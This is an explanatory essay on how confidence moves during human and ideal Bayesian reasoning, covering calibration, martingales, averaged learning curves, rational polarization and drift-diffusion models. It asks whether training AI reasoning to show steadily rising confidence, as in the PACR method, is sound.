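# Confidence during human deliberation, and whether it is a sound target for training AI reasoning

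## What it means for confidence to rise during reasoning

People commonly picture thinking as a steady gain in certainty. Someone starts on a hard question with little idea of the answer, grows surer while working on it, and stops when sure enough. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024), a review of research on how people judge their own thinking, begins with a student revising for an exam. She is unsure whether she knows the material, so she goes back to the books until her doubts shrink.

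Some methods for training AI reward reasoning in which the system's confidence in the correct answer keeps rising. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), for example, starts from the premise that this confidence should have "a generally ascending trend" in well-formed reasoning. The paper takes the idea from research on language comprehension, in which readers and listeners update their expectations with each word and the right interpretation becomes more likely as context accumulates.

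Large language models are programs that generate text a small piece at a time by giving a probability to every possible next piece. Before giving its final answer to a problem, a model can write out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. These steps can change the answer because each new piece of text depends on the text before it.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. For problems with checkable answers, the score is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, which doesn't show which steps in a long trace helped. Yoon and colleagues add their reward for rising confidence to fill that gap.

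### Confidence, calibration and overconfidence

The word "confidence" has different meanings in different fields. Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs (2016), in *Confidence and certainty*, proposed defining it as the probability that a decision or proposition is correct. Fleming uses it only for beliefs about the success of one's own judgments and actions, and uses "certainty" for beliefs about anything else. Both uses include the probability, or the rating on some scale, that a reasoner gives to an answer being correct, so the term has a definite meaning only when the answer is specified.

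Researchers usually measure people's confidence by asking them. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes two ways to measure a language model's confidence. The explicit way is to prompt the model to state a percentage. The implicit way is to infer its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or from how often it repeats the same answer. The assigned probabilities tend to track accuracy better than the stated percentages do.

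Suppose a student answers twenty quiz questions, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 60%. If nine of the first ten answers and six of the second ten are right, she is calibrated, meaning her confidence matches her accuracy at each level. If only seven and five are right, her average confidence is still 75% but her accuracy is 60%, so she is overconfident by 15 points. If seven and eight are right, her average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, but she is overconfident on the first ten and underconfident on the second. Many psychological studies compare only the averages, so they can miss this kind of miscalibration. *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* (Ackerman, Binah-Pollak and Lauterman, 2023), for example, measures calibration as the gap between a person's mean confidence and success rate.

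Calibration is a property of many answers, since a single answer given with 80% confidence is either right or wrong. It can also change during reasoning. If the student's confidence typically rises from 60% to 90% while she works, but her answers are right 60% of the time both before and after, the extra thought has made her overconfident by 30 percentage points without improving her accuracy.

### Four quantities under one name

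Imagine that someone has to say which city lies farther north, Rome or New York. The correct answer is Rome. Her thinking might go like this:

| What comes to mind | Probability she gives to Rome, the true answer | Confidence in the answer she currently favours |
|---|---|---|
| First impression | 30% | 70% (New York) |
| New York has harsh winters | 20% | 80% (New York) |
| Naples is about level with New York, and Rome is north of Naples | 90% | 90% (Rome) |

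Over the same minute of thought, her confidence in the answer she favours rises at every step, but the probability she gives to the true answer drops first and then rises sharply. A researcher who reported only that "confidence rose steadily" would be describing the first column correctly but not the second.

Confidence in the answer finally given is a third quantity. Most experiments measure it once, after the response, and in this example it is 90%. Researchers can trace it back through the earlier steps only once they know the final answer. Since she settled on Rome, the trace runs 30%, 20%, 90%. If she had stopped after thinking about winters, her final answer would have been New York and the trace would have run 70%, 80%.

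The fourth quantity is the feeling of being close to a solution. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, had people mark how near they felt to the solution every 15 seconds on a line from "cold" to "hot". These warmth ratings are not probabilities that anything is correct. A person halfway through an equation may feel very warm without yet having an answer. Some scales mix nearness to a solution with confidence in an answer. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, had people give ratings during solving on a scale from "I still have no idea" to "I'm sure I found it", then asked at the end how confident they were that their answer was correct. A low rating during solving could mean that a person had a doubtful answer or no answer, so a rise from the first rating to the last may partly reflect finding an answer.

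Only someone who already knows the true answer can track its probability. The woman in the example has a probability for Rome and another for New York, but she does not know which one should rise. Yoon and colleagues can track the right probability because they use training problems with an answer key. After each step of a reasoning trace, they append a short phrase such as "So the final answer is" and compute the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. They can compute this number, the ground-truth confidence, only for questions whose answers are already known.

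A reasoner cannot have confidence in her final answer until she has one. While she is working, she can rely only on her confidence in the answer she currently favours and her feeling of being close to a solution, and both can mislead her. If there are two possible answers and she favours the wrong one, any rise in her confidence in it lowers her confidence in the right one by the same amount. On open-ended problems, a person who has not thought of the right answer gives it no probability in any ordinary sense, while a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to any string of text.

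### Three claims about a rise

A confidence trajectory is the sequence of confidence values c₀, c₁, …, cₙ over one piece of reasoning, where c₀ is the value at the start and cₙ is the final value. "Confidence rises during reasoning" can mean at least three things about such sequences.

In the strictest sense, confidence rises if its trajectory is monotone, meaning that no value is lower than the one before it. In a much weaker sense, it rises if it ends higher than it began (cₙ > c₀). The trajectory 40%, 70%, 30%, 60% rises in the weaker sense but not the strictest, because it falls 40 points in the middle. In a third sense, confidence rises on average across many trajectories, although it may fall in some of them. If nine people move from 50% to 70% and a tenth person drops from 50% to 10%, the group average still rises from 50% to 64%.

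If "on average" refers to the changes within a single trajectory, a positive average shows only that confidence ended higher than it started. The intermediate values cancel when the changes are added, leaving cₙ − c₀, so the average doesn't show how confidence moved in between.

The claim that confidence rises monotonically also depends on how the reasoning is divided into steps. In the Rome example, confidence in the favoured answer rose from 80% to 90% between two readings, but the favoured answer changed. If her probability for Rome moved continuously from 20% to 90%, it passed through 50%, and her confidence in whichever answer she favoured was then also only 50%. More frequent readings would have shown this dip. Widely spaced readings can hide a fall, but they can't create one. Researchers divide the steps differently. Ackerman collected most of the ratings at 15-second intervals, while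 Yoon and colleagues start a new step at each line break or full stop and merge very short fragments with the step before.

### What averaged curves hide

Psychologists often present their results as a curve averaged over many people. Such a curve can show that average confidence rose, but not that any individual's confidence rose gradually, or even that it never fell.

Suppose ten people are working on a puzzle, and each has 0% confidence until they find the answer and 100% afterwards. The first finds it after 10 seconds, the second after 20, and so on up to the tenth at 100 seconds. At 30 seconds three people have the answer, so average confidence is 30%, and at 70 seconds it is 70%. The average rises steadily over the whole period, even though each person's confidence goes from 0% to 100% in a single jump.

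A slight change to the example makes the average hide actual falls. Let everyone start at 30%, sink to 10% during the last ten seconds before the answer comes, and then jump to 100%. Readings at 5, 15 and 25 seconds give averages of 28%, 35% and 42%, and the later ones continue upwards to 91% and finally 100%. The average goes up at every reading, while nine of the ten people show a fall in their own readings. (The first solver is already at the low point when the readings begin.)

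Researchers on learning have known about this problem for decades, and their data show that it occurs in practice. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect accuracy at different points in a long task. The averaged curve rose smoothly, showing "what no participant was doing". They then aligned real participants' records at the moment each person mastered a sorting rule. Accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points between two successive blocks of six trials, from near chance to near ceiling. Aligning records can exaggerate a jump, because the blocks just before mastery cannot by definition contain high scores. In a further simulation, Smith and Ell found that this distortion was negligible for jumps of the size they observed.

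Musfeld and Oberauer (2026), in *Revisiting Hebb*, reached a similar conclusion about memory for repeated lists, which psychologists had long described as improving a little with each repetition. They fitted a model to individual records from two experiments with about 300 people each, and found that learning typically started after a delay and then went faster than the averaged curve suggested. Some participants never learned the repeated list. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 learning curves from four cognitive tasks and found that people often improved in separate stretches, with a brief drop in performance between them.

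These studies measured performance over many trials, not confidence within one piece of reasoning, so they cannot show that confidence jumps or dips in the same way. But averaging can hide jumps and dips in either measure, so a claim that confidence rises at every step needs data from individual trajectories.

### Working towards a target

The everyday picture has a counterpart in psychology, the discrepancy reduction model, which Ackerman traces to 1990 work by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens. It began as an account of how people memorise. A learner sets a target for how well she wants to know something, judges how well she knows it now, and keeps studying until her judgment meets the target. Later researchers applied the model to problem solving, where the person gathers support for the solution she is currently considering until she is confident enough in it.

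The target depends on circumstances. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, gives the example of a student for whom a test score of 80% is good enough, and notes that time pressure also affects the target. The paper also describes wide agreement among researchers that people gain confidence as they spend time learning or thinking.

The stopping rule requires only that confidence eventually reach the target, although the usual description of it implies a steady rise. With a target of 80%, for example, confidence could go from 50% to 65%, fall to 45%, and then rise to 60% and finally 80%. Anyone who starts below the target and stops on reaching it will end more confident than they began, whether or not their confidence is accurate. A rise from start to finish is therefore weak evidence that the thinking was good.

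Ackerman reports that studies across many tasks find people less confident in answers that took them longer. This mostly contradicts the model, because people who always stop at the same target should be about equally confident in answers that took ten seconds and answers that took two minutes. The model also implies that a person whose confidence never reached the target would go on thinking forever. Yet Ackerman and colleagues note that confidence sometimes does not grow with effort, because the person lacks the necessary knowledge or cannot think of an acceptable solution.

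A newer account, the metareasoning framework that Ackerman and Valerie Thompson put forward in 2017, allows confidence to vary more during reasoning. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* (Richardson and Ball, 2024) describes it as a theory of how people monitor "fluctuating" certainty while they reason. High confidence partway through encourages a person to continue with her current approach, while low confidence may lead her to change strategy, ask for help or give up. A drop in confidence can therefore lead her to abandon a wrong approach.

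## How an ideal reasoner's confidence moves

Whether a fall in confidence is a fault depends partly on whether someone who made no mistakes would also lose confidence. Probability theory describes such a reasoner, whom statisticians call a Bayesian. She gives every claim a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. The new probability is the old one multiplied by how likely the evidence was if the claim is true, then divided by how likely the evidence was overall.

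We can work out most of what follows from an example with two urns. Urn A holds 60% red balls and 40% blue, and urn B holds 40% red and 60% blue. A friend tosses a fair coin to pick one of them and doesn't say which. The reasoner draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Before the first draw, she gives each urn a probability of 50%. A red first ball raises her probability for urn A to 60%, and a blue one lowers it to 40%.

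### Why she cannot expect to become surer

Before the first draw she thinks the two colours are equally likely, so her expected probability for urn A after the draw is the average of 60% and 40%, which is the 50% she already has. If the first ball is red, a second red ball would take her from 60% to 69.2%, and a blue one would take her back to 50%. Because urn A is now more likely, the chance that the next ball is red has risen to 52%. Weighted by the chances of red and blue, the average of 69.2% and 50% is 60%, which is again her current probability.

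The same thing happens with any claim H and any kind of evidence. Write e for each thing she might observe. Her expected later probability for H is

Σ P(e) × P(H given e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H).

Each product in the first sum is the probability that H is true and e turns up. Adding these probabilities over all possible observations gives the probability of H. A Bayesian's probability for any particular claim is a martingale, which is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to test language models.

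"Expected" here means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is. A Bayesian can still be nearly certain that her confidence is about to rise. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If ten days remain and the chance of a gaffe is 6.7% a day, he has a 50% chance of winning. Each quiet day raises that chance, to 53.6%, then 57.4%, and eventually 100%, while a gaffe drops it to zero. An observer is 93% sure that her confidence in his victory will be higher tomorrow, and in half of all such campaigns it rises every day. Her expected confidence tomorrow is still 50%, because the small chance of a fall to zero offsets the likely rise of 3.6 points.

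An ideal reasoner's confidence can rise without ever falling. This is common when each piece of evidence is usually a small confirmation but could, rarely, be a refutation, as when someone checks a proof line by line and could hit a fatal error at any point. But an ideal reasoner can't expect her confidence to rise in every case, or even on average.

### What changes when the claim is true

The pattern is different for an onlooker who already knows the answer. The difference is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a claim's probability to the probability of its negation. With log-odds, Bayes' rule becomes addition: each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A red ball is 1.5 times as likely from urn A as from urn B, so each red ball adds ln 1.5, or 0.405,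 to the log-odds of urn A, and each blue ball subtracts 0.405.

If the friend did pick urn A, 60% of draws come up red, and the log-odds change on average by 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081 per draw. After 50 draws that adds up to about 4.05, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. The average gain has a name, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For observations x that have probabilities P(x) if the claim is true and Q(x) if it is false, it equals

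D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

This sum is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical, in which case the observations provide no evidence about the claim. So if a claim is true, useful evidence raises its log-odds on average.

The same holds for the probability itself. Hart and Rinott (2020) give an example in *Posterior Probabilities*. Alice is a Bayesian who doesn't know whether a claim is true. Carroll knows it is true and tries to predict Alice's probability after the next piece of evidence. Alice expects her probability to stay the same, but Carroll expects it to rise.

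Their proof takes a few lines. Let p be Alice's present probability and q one of the values it might take next. If she moves to q, she then thinks the claim is true with probability q. By Bayes' rule, Carroll's probability that she will move to q is therefore q/p times her own, so he gives more weight to high values and less to low ones. Averaging q with Carroll's weights gives p + Var(q)/p. In the urn example, the first draw moves Alice to 60% or 40%, a variance of 0.01, so Carroll expects 0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 52%. Hart and Rinott credit the point about averages to earlier work, including a 2014 paper by Francetich and Kreps, and remark that none of the colleagues they asked knew it.

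The two results are compatible because they are averages over different sets of cases. Alice's probability for urn A rises on average from 50% to 52% if A is the true urn, and falls to 48% if B is. Carroll averages only over cases where A is the true urn, while Alice has to average over both, so for her the rise and fall cancel exactly. A training method like PACR puts the scorer in Carroll's position, because it scores reasoning by the probability of an answer already known to be correct. The proof offered in support of PACR also uses Carroll's position.

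On the log-odds scale, Alice can expect her confidence in a claim she already favours to rise. When she is at 60% for urn A, she expects her log-odds to go up by 0.016 on the next draw, even though she expects her probability to stay at 60%. Both can be true because equal steps in log-odds cover fewer percentage points the further they are from 50%. The martingale property holds for probabilities, but not in general for measures that take their logarithm.

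When there are three or more possibilities, belief in a false claim can rise on average along with belief in the true one, as Hart and Rinott show in a companion paper with the same main title (2022). With only two, the false one must fall as the true one rises. Suppose three urns contain 60%, 50% and 10% red balls, each is equally likely at the start, and the 50% urn is the true one. After one draw, the average probability of the true urn rises from 33.3% to 34.7%, but that of the 60% urn rises further, to 36.1%. Both gain because the draw, on average, lowers the probability of the 10% urn. An ideal reasoner can therefore become surer for a while of a false hypothesis that is close to the true one. Enough draws would all but rule out the 60% urn too, but before false hypotheses are ruled out, average belief in one can rise and fall several times, even with evidence as simple as coin tosses.

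### How often the truth loses ground

Individual runs can differ greatly from the average. When urn A is the true one, each draw has a 40% chance of being blue, which lowers her confidence in A. The chance that ten consecutive draws all raise it is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A training method that required confidence to rise at every step would therefore reject more than 99% of these ten-draw trajectories, even though the reasoning in all of them is flawless.

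Most of these reasoners favour the wrong urn at some point. Let r be the chance that blue balls ever outnumber red ones by one if a reasoner keeps drawing for ever. Either the first ball is blue (40%), or it is red (60%) and blue must then gain two balls on red, one at a time, each with chance r. So r = 0.4 + 0.6r², which gives r = 1 or r = 2/3. The answer is 2/3, because red balls gain on blue ones in the long run. Two thirds of ideal reasoners therefore give the wrong urn 60% or more at some point. Reaching 69.2% takes a blue lead of two, which has a chance of 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%.

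The same arithmetic applies to sports teams that lose after leading. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026) calculates how high the eventual loser's probability of winning should have climbed during a game if the forecasts are sound. If the teams are evenly matched and the forecasts move without sudden jumps, the chance that the loser's probability reached x or more is (1 − x)/x. A third of losing teams should therefore have had at least a 75% chance of winning at some point, and one in nine at least a 90% chance.

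The evidence is also unlikely to mislead her very far. A result in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) implies that, for any fraction δ, her probability for the true hypothesis has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. If she starts at 50% for the truth, she has at least a 90% chance of never going below 5%, though smaller drops are still common.

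She can't escape the martingale property by choosing when to stop, either. Suppose she wants to believe in urn A and decides to keep drawing until her probability for it reaches 60%. If A is the true urn, she is certain to get there eventually. If B is, she gets there two times in three, so overall she succeeds five times in six. In the remaining sixth of cases, she keeps drawing while her probability for A sinks towards zero. In the limit, her average probability for A is 5/6 × 60% = 50%, which is where she started. Her 60% is also accurate when she reaches it, since A is the true urn in 60% of those cases.

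### The leading answer and the final answer

The martingale property applies to a fixed claim, such as "this is urn A", but someone working on a problem is more likely to notice her confidence in whichever answer is ahead. With two options, if p is her probability for one of them, this confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, which traces a V shape as p goes from 0 to 1. Because this curve bends upwards, Jensen's inequality applies, and the curve's average height over several points is at least its height at their average. The average of her possible next values of p is her present p, so her expected confidence in the leading answer after the next observation is at least as high as her confidence now.

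In the urn example, the reasoner's average confidence in the more likely urn starts at 50%, rises to 60% after one draw, stays there after two, and reaches 64.8% after three. The second draw doesn't change the average because it can only support the leading urn or produce a tie. In a single run, though, there is a 48% chance that the second draw produces a tie and lowers her confidence from 60% to 50%.

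These averages also match how often she is right. After three draws, she picks the urn that matches the majority colour and is right 64.8% of the time. The match holds at every stage because an ideal reasoner with the right starting probabilities is calibrated, so her accuracy rises with her average confidence in the leading answer.

Looking back from the final answer makes the rise even smoother. Suppose she chooses an urn after three draws, and a researcher then traces her earlier confidence in that urn. The last column below shows the averages.

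| Balls drawn | Probability for urn A | Probability for the true urn | Confidence in the leading urn | Confidence in the urn chosen after three draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 52% | 60% | 55.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 53.8% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 55.6% | 64.8% | 64.8% |

Much of that rise comes from selection. She chose the urn that was ahead at the end, so the last column includes only runs that finished in that urn's favour. The rise also occurs when the draws carry no information. Suppose both urns actually hold half red and half blue balls, but she still believes in the 60/40 split. She picks the right urn half the time, and her average probability for urn A stays at 50%. Yet her average confidence in the urn she finally picks goes from 50% to 55%, then 59.6%, then 64.3%, almost the same rise as before.

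An ideal reasoner shows the pattern with any number of options. By Jensen's inequality, her expected final confidence in whichever option ends up leading is at least as high as her initial confidence in the option that led at the start. The eventual leader can't have started higher than that. A study that records confidence in people's eventual answers should therefore find an upward trend, whether or not the thinking helped.

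### How much beliefs should move

The martingale property also limits how much confidence can move on average. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of squared changes in probability. They measure uncertainty about a claim as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even chance and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If she eventually learns the answer, her expected total movement equals the uncertainty she started with.

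They illustrate this with someone watching two tosses of a fair coin and wondering whether both will be heads. She begins at 25%, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, she moves to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16 either way. If it is tails, she moves to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty. In general, when a belief moves from p to p′ in one step, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − p′), which averages zero because of the martingale property. If the difference is positive on average, beliefs tend to move back towards 50% in a way someone could have predicted.

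This catches errors that calibration misses. A forgetful reasoner who looks only at the latest ball might say 60% for urn A after every red one and 40% after every blue one. She is perfectly calibrated, because the urn she favours is the true one 60% of the time. But she keeps changing her mind without learning anything, and after about fourteen draws her expected movement exceeds 0.25, the amount expected of a Bayesian who reaches certainty.

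A single trajectory can move enough to be suspicious. A Bayesian who starts at 50% and ends up learning the truth has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07, which nine swings between 25% and 75% would exceed. A smooth trajectory is not suspicious on its own, because the politician who never slips up produces a slow climb in tiny steps half the time. A steady rise in confidence in one reasoning trace is therefore no evidence of a fault, but it also can't show that the reasoner would have responded properly to bad news.

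Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteer forecasters, who gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Random error in the reports is an unlikely explanation, because it would have needed a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%. The tendency also seemed to be a personal trait, since forecasters with a lot of excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have it in the second half too. They were paid for taking part, not for being right, which might have made them careless. By the same test, a website's running predictions of baseball games moved 7% too little, and a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount.

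Excess movement alone doesn't show which error caused it, because overreacting to new evidence and neglecting what one knew before can both produce it in a single update. Underreaction and confirmation bias produce too little movement. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If people react the same way to considerations that come to mind during thought, a string of minor points would shift their confidence too much, and a decisive point would shift it too little.

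### Thinking without new evidence

All of this concerns a reasoner who observes something new, but a person thinking about Rome and New York receives no new facts from outside. Remembering where Naples lies may be something like drawing a ball. Working out a consequence of what one already knows is harder to fit into the theory, because a perfect Bayesian has already worked out all the consequences of what she knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, she must be at least as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, to use an example from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). She would never need to calculate anything, so strictly speaking probability theory has no account of how confidence should move during a calculation.

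The statistician I. J. Good, who had noticed the problem by 1950, later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone. Chess was a natural example for him because a player can see the whole board, yet her probability of winning from a given position changes as she, or her computer, looks further ahead. Good's concept allows for such changes but doesn't specify which of them are reasonable.

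Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for a reasoner's probabilities that treats them as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. A reasoner meets the standard, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profit from its prices while risking only a limited amount. The researchers also found an algorithm that meets the standard. When it has no quick way to compute a distant digit of π, for instance, it comes to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7.

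One of their theorems, "No Expected Net Update", is the martingale property applied to reasoning without new evidence. A logical inductor's probability for a statement today approximately equals what it expects that probability to be on a chosen later day. If a price in the market were predictably going to rise, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. A related theorem concerns trust in one's later self. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, then on that supposition it already gives the statement at least 95%.

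It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary thinking. The approximation becomes good only in the long run, over an endless sequence of statements, and the paper presenting the algorithm describes it as impractical and slow to converge. The theorem doesn't bound the error during any particular hour of thought. The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about, which a person must do all the time. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a similar requirement for procedures that estimate a mathematical quantity from whatever arguments they have been given. A procedure's current estimate should equal its prediction of the estimate it would make if it were given more arguments.

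Each of these proposals suggests that someone who knows an hour of reflection usually makes her ten percentage points more confident in a particular conclusion should ask why she isn't more confident already. Either the extra confidence is justified, in which case she could adopt some of it now, or it isn't, and she should discount it when it comes.

### Can a predictable shift be rational?

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, thinks there is a third possibility. He points out that people can often foresee which way their opinions will go. Someone with a puzzling new pain, for example, can predict that an hour of searching the internet will leave her more worried. On the standard view she is making a mistake, either now or later, but Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that she need not be if her evidence is ambiguous, meaning that she can't be sure what the rational response to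 it is.

Dorst's main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin toss determined whether it can. If she finds a word ("planet"), she knows the answer. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may have missed an obvious one. In his model, there is no word half the time, she finds a word a quarter of the time, and she misses one a quarter of the time.

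A standard Bayesian who fails to find a word lowers their confidence that there is one to 1/3, and the average over all cases is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, as the martingale property requires. But Dorst supposes that a string with a hidden word looks a little more word-like, and that Haley ought to respond to this even though she can't be certain she has noticed it. The rational probability that there is a word is then 2/3 when she has missed one and 1/3 when there is none. The average becomes 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 58%, so she can foresee that her rational confidence will rise by about eight points on average.

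Dorst argues that this is rational because Haley's new probability is at least as close to the truth as the standard Bayesian's in all three situations, and closer in one. He proves that if a reasoner can always be certain what the rational response is, the updates she should expect to improve her decisions are exactly the ones with the martingale property. If she can't always be certain, some updates that she should expect to improve her decisions will also move her confidence in a predictable direction. Over a long series of puzzles these small shifts add up, and she can become confident of things she now doubts.

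In this model 2/3 is the right response only if there is a word, so if Haley knew that 2/3 was right, she should conclude that there is a word and go to 100%. Dorst argues that she can notice she is at 2/3 without knowing that it is right, because she can be unsure whether the probability she has is the one it would be rational for her to have.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the model at an earlier point. Whether Haley notices that the string looks word-like is an observation like any other. If she starts with a probability for every combination of what she might notice and whether there is a word, she can update by Bayes' rule, and the predictable shift disappears. The post accepts that nobody can keep all these probabilities in her head and that real beliefs will drift as a result, but it treats the drift as a sign of imperfect rationality.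 The philosopher Bernhard Salow had earlier taken the oddity of predictable shifts as a reason to deny that evidence can be ambiguous in this sense.

A comment under the post adds a betting objection. Suppose Haley expects her probability of heads, which means that there is a word, to rise from 50% to 52% on average. Someone could buy a one-dollar bet on heads from her now for 50 cents, and also pay 48 cents for a one-dollar bet on tails that she will hand over after the puzzle. The buyer would spend 98 cents and be certain to collect a dollar. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Haley has to agree to the second price in advance. She now thinks a bet on tails is worth 50 cents, so she can refuse to sell it for 48, whatever she expects to think later. Another commenter anticipates this reply and asks why she would refuse if she expects the bet to be worth less to her in a few seconds.

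The dispute depends on whether a thinker can always tell what she has learned. If she can, any foreseeable rise in confidence is an error. Otherwise, some foreseeable rises may be harmless, but which way confidence shifts still depends on which conclusion is easier to recognise. Dorst imagines a second player, Thomas, who gets a solvable puzzle when the same coin lands tails. His confidence should shift towards tails and Haley's towards heads, so at most one of them can be moving towards the truth.

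## Evidence accumulation in simple decisions

Psychologists study decisions in which people, like the reasoner with the urns, can stop gathering evidence whenever they like. In a typical experiment, someone watches a cloud of flickering dots and decides which way it is moving. Some of the dots drift up or down together while the rest move at random. Each moment of watching gives her a little unreliable evidence, as each ball from the urn did. In the drift-diffusion model, she adds up this evidence until she has enough to decide.

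### How the model works

The central quantity is a running total, x, of the evidence for "up" minus the evidence for "down". It starts at zero if the viewer has no reason to expect either direction, and nearer to one answer if she does. From then on it changes according to

dx = v dt + s dW.

Here dt is a very short time, and v is the drift, the average speed at which the evidence moves. Drift is positive if the dots are moving up, negative if they are moving down, and larger in size when more of the dots move together. The second term is noise, where dW is a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and variance dt, and s sets the size of the noise. The model also has two bounds, at a and −a. The viewer answers "up" as soon as x reaches the upper bound and "down" as soon as x reaches the lower one. Her measured response time is slightly longer than the time x takes to reach a bound,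 because seeing the dots and making the response also take time.

If she knows how strong the motion is but not its direction, her log-odds for "up" are 2vx/s², where v is the size of the drift. So x is like the lead of red balls over blue, and stopping at a bound is like stopping at a fixed probability. When all the choices are equally difficult, no other rule reaches the same accuracy in less time on average.

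Suppose the dots are moving up, with v = 1 per second, s = 1 and a = 1. The viewer is then right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average to decide. The table below compares the mean path, which is the average of many paths with the bounds removed, with one path the equation could produce.

| Time (seconds) | Mean path | One path | Probability of "up" on that path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
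| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.21 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 61% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 76% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 85% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 (decides "up") | 88% |

The phrase "accumulating confidence" describes the mean path, which climbs steadily. The single path falls in four of its ten steps and favours the wrong answer for a while. This is typical, because with these settings the evidence has a 38% chance of falling over any tenth of a second. The chance is 46% over a hundredth of a second and approaches 50% as the intervals get shorter. On a fine enough scale, every path in the model falls repeatedly, including those that end in quick, correct decisions. The best-known theory of how people accumulate evidence therefore predicts that the evidence rises on average,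 but not at every step.

### Why a fixed bound gives every decision the same confidence

Suppose the urn reasoner stops as soon as one colour is three balls ahead. Her log-odds are then 3 × 0.405, or a probability of 77%, whether she needed three draws or 33. She is perfectly calibrated, because she picks the right urn 77% of the time, but she can't use her confidence to tell her correct choices from her mistakes, since it is always the same.

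The drift-diffusion model's fixed bound creates the same problem as the discrepancy reduction model's fixed target. As Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, a fixed bound implies equal confidence in fast and slow decisions, but people are usually less sure of the slow ones.

Rosenbaum, Glickman and colleagues (2022), in *The Cognition/Metacognition Trade-Off*, simulated a task in which pairs of two-digit numbers appear one after another and the decision maker judges which side has the higher average. When the simulated decision makers stopped once their running total reached a fixed bound, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.07. It was above zero because the last number can carry the total past the bound by a varying amount. When they instead took a set number of samples, chosen to give the same accuracy,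 the correlation was 0.30. Stopping at a fixed bound is the most efficient way to decide, but it gives a person less information about which of her decisions are right.

One way around this is to give each answer its own total. In the psychologist Douglas Vickers's model from the 1970s, the first total to reach a threshold wins, and confidence depends on the balance of evidence, meaning the winner's lead over the loser. If the threshold is ten units, a win by 10 to 3 gives high confidence and a win by 10 to 9 gives low confidence. Keeping separate totals makes decisions less efficient, because under common assumptions the best method is to track only the difference between the two. The totals must also be partly independent. Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014) explain in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time* that if every gain for "up" were an equal loss for "down",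 the loser's total would always be the same at the moment of decision and so would provide no information.

Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer's two-stage model, published in 2010, uses ordinary drift-diffusion for the choice, then lets evidence keep accumulating briefly before the person reports her confidence. The first stage has the same problem as any other fixed bound. But if the drift varies from trial to trial, decisions with a strong drift tend to be faster and to gain more support afterwards, so the model predicts lower confidence in slow decisions. Pleskac and Busemeyer found that this effect was weaker in the model than in their data. The model also has trouble when people report their choice and confidence at the same instant, because there is no time for a second stage.

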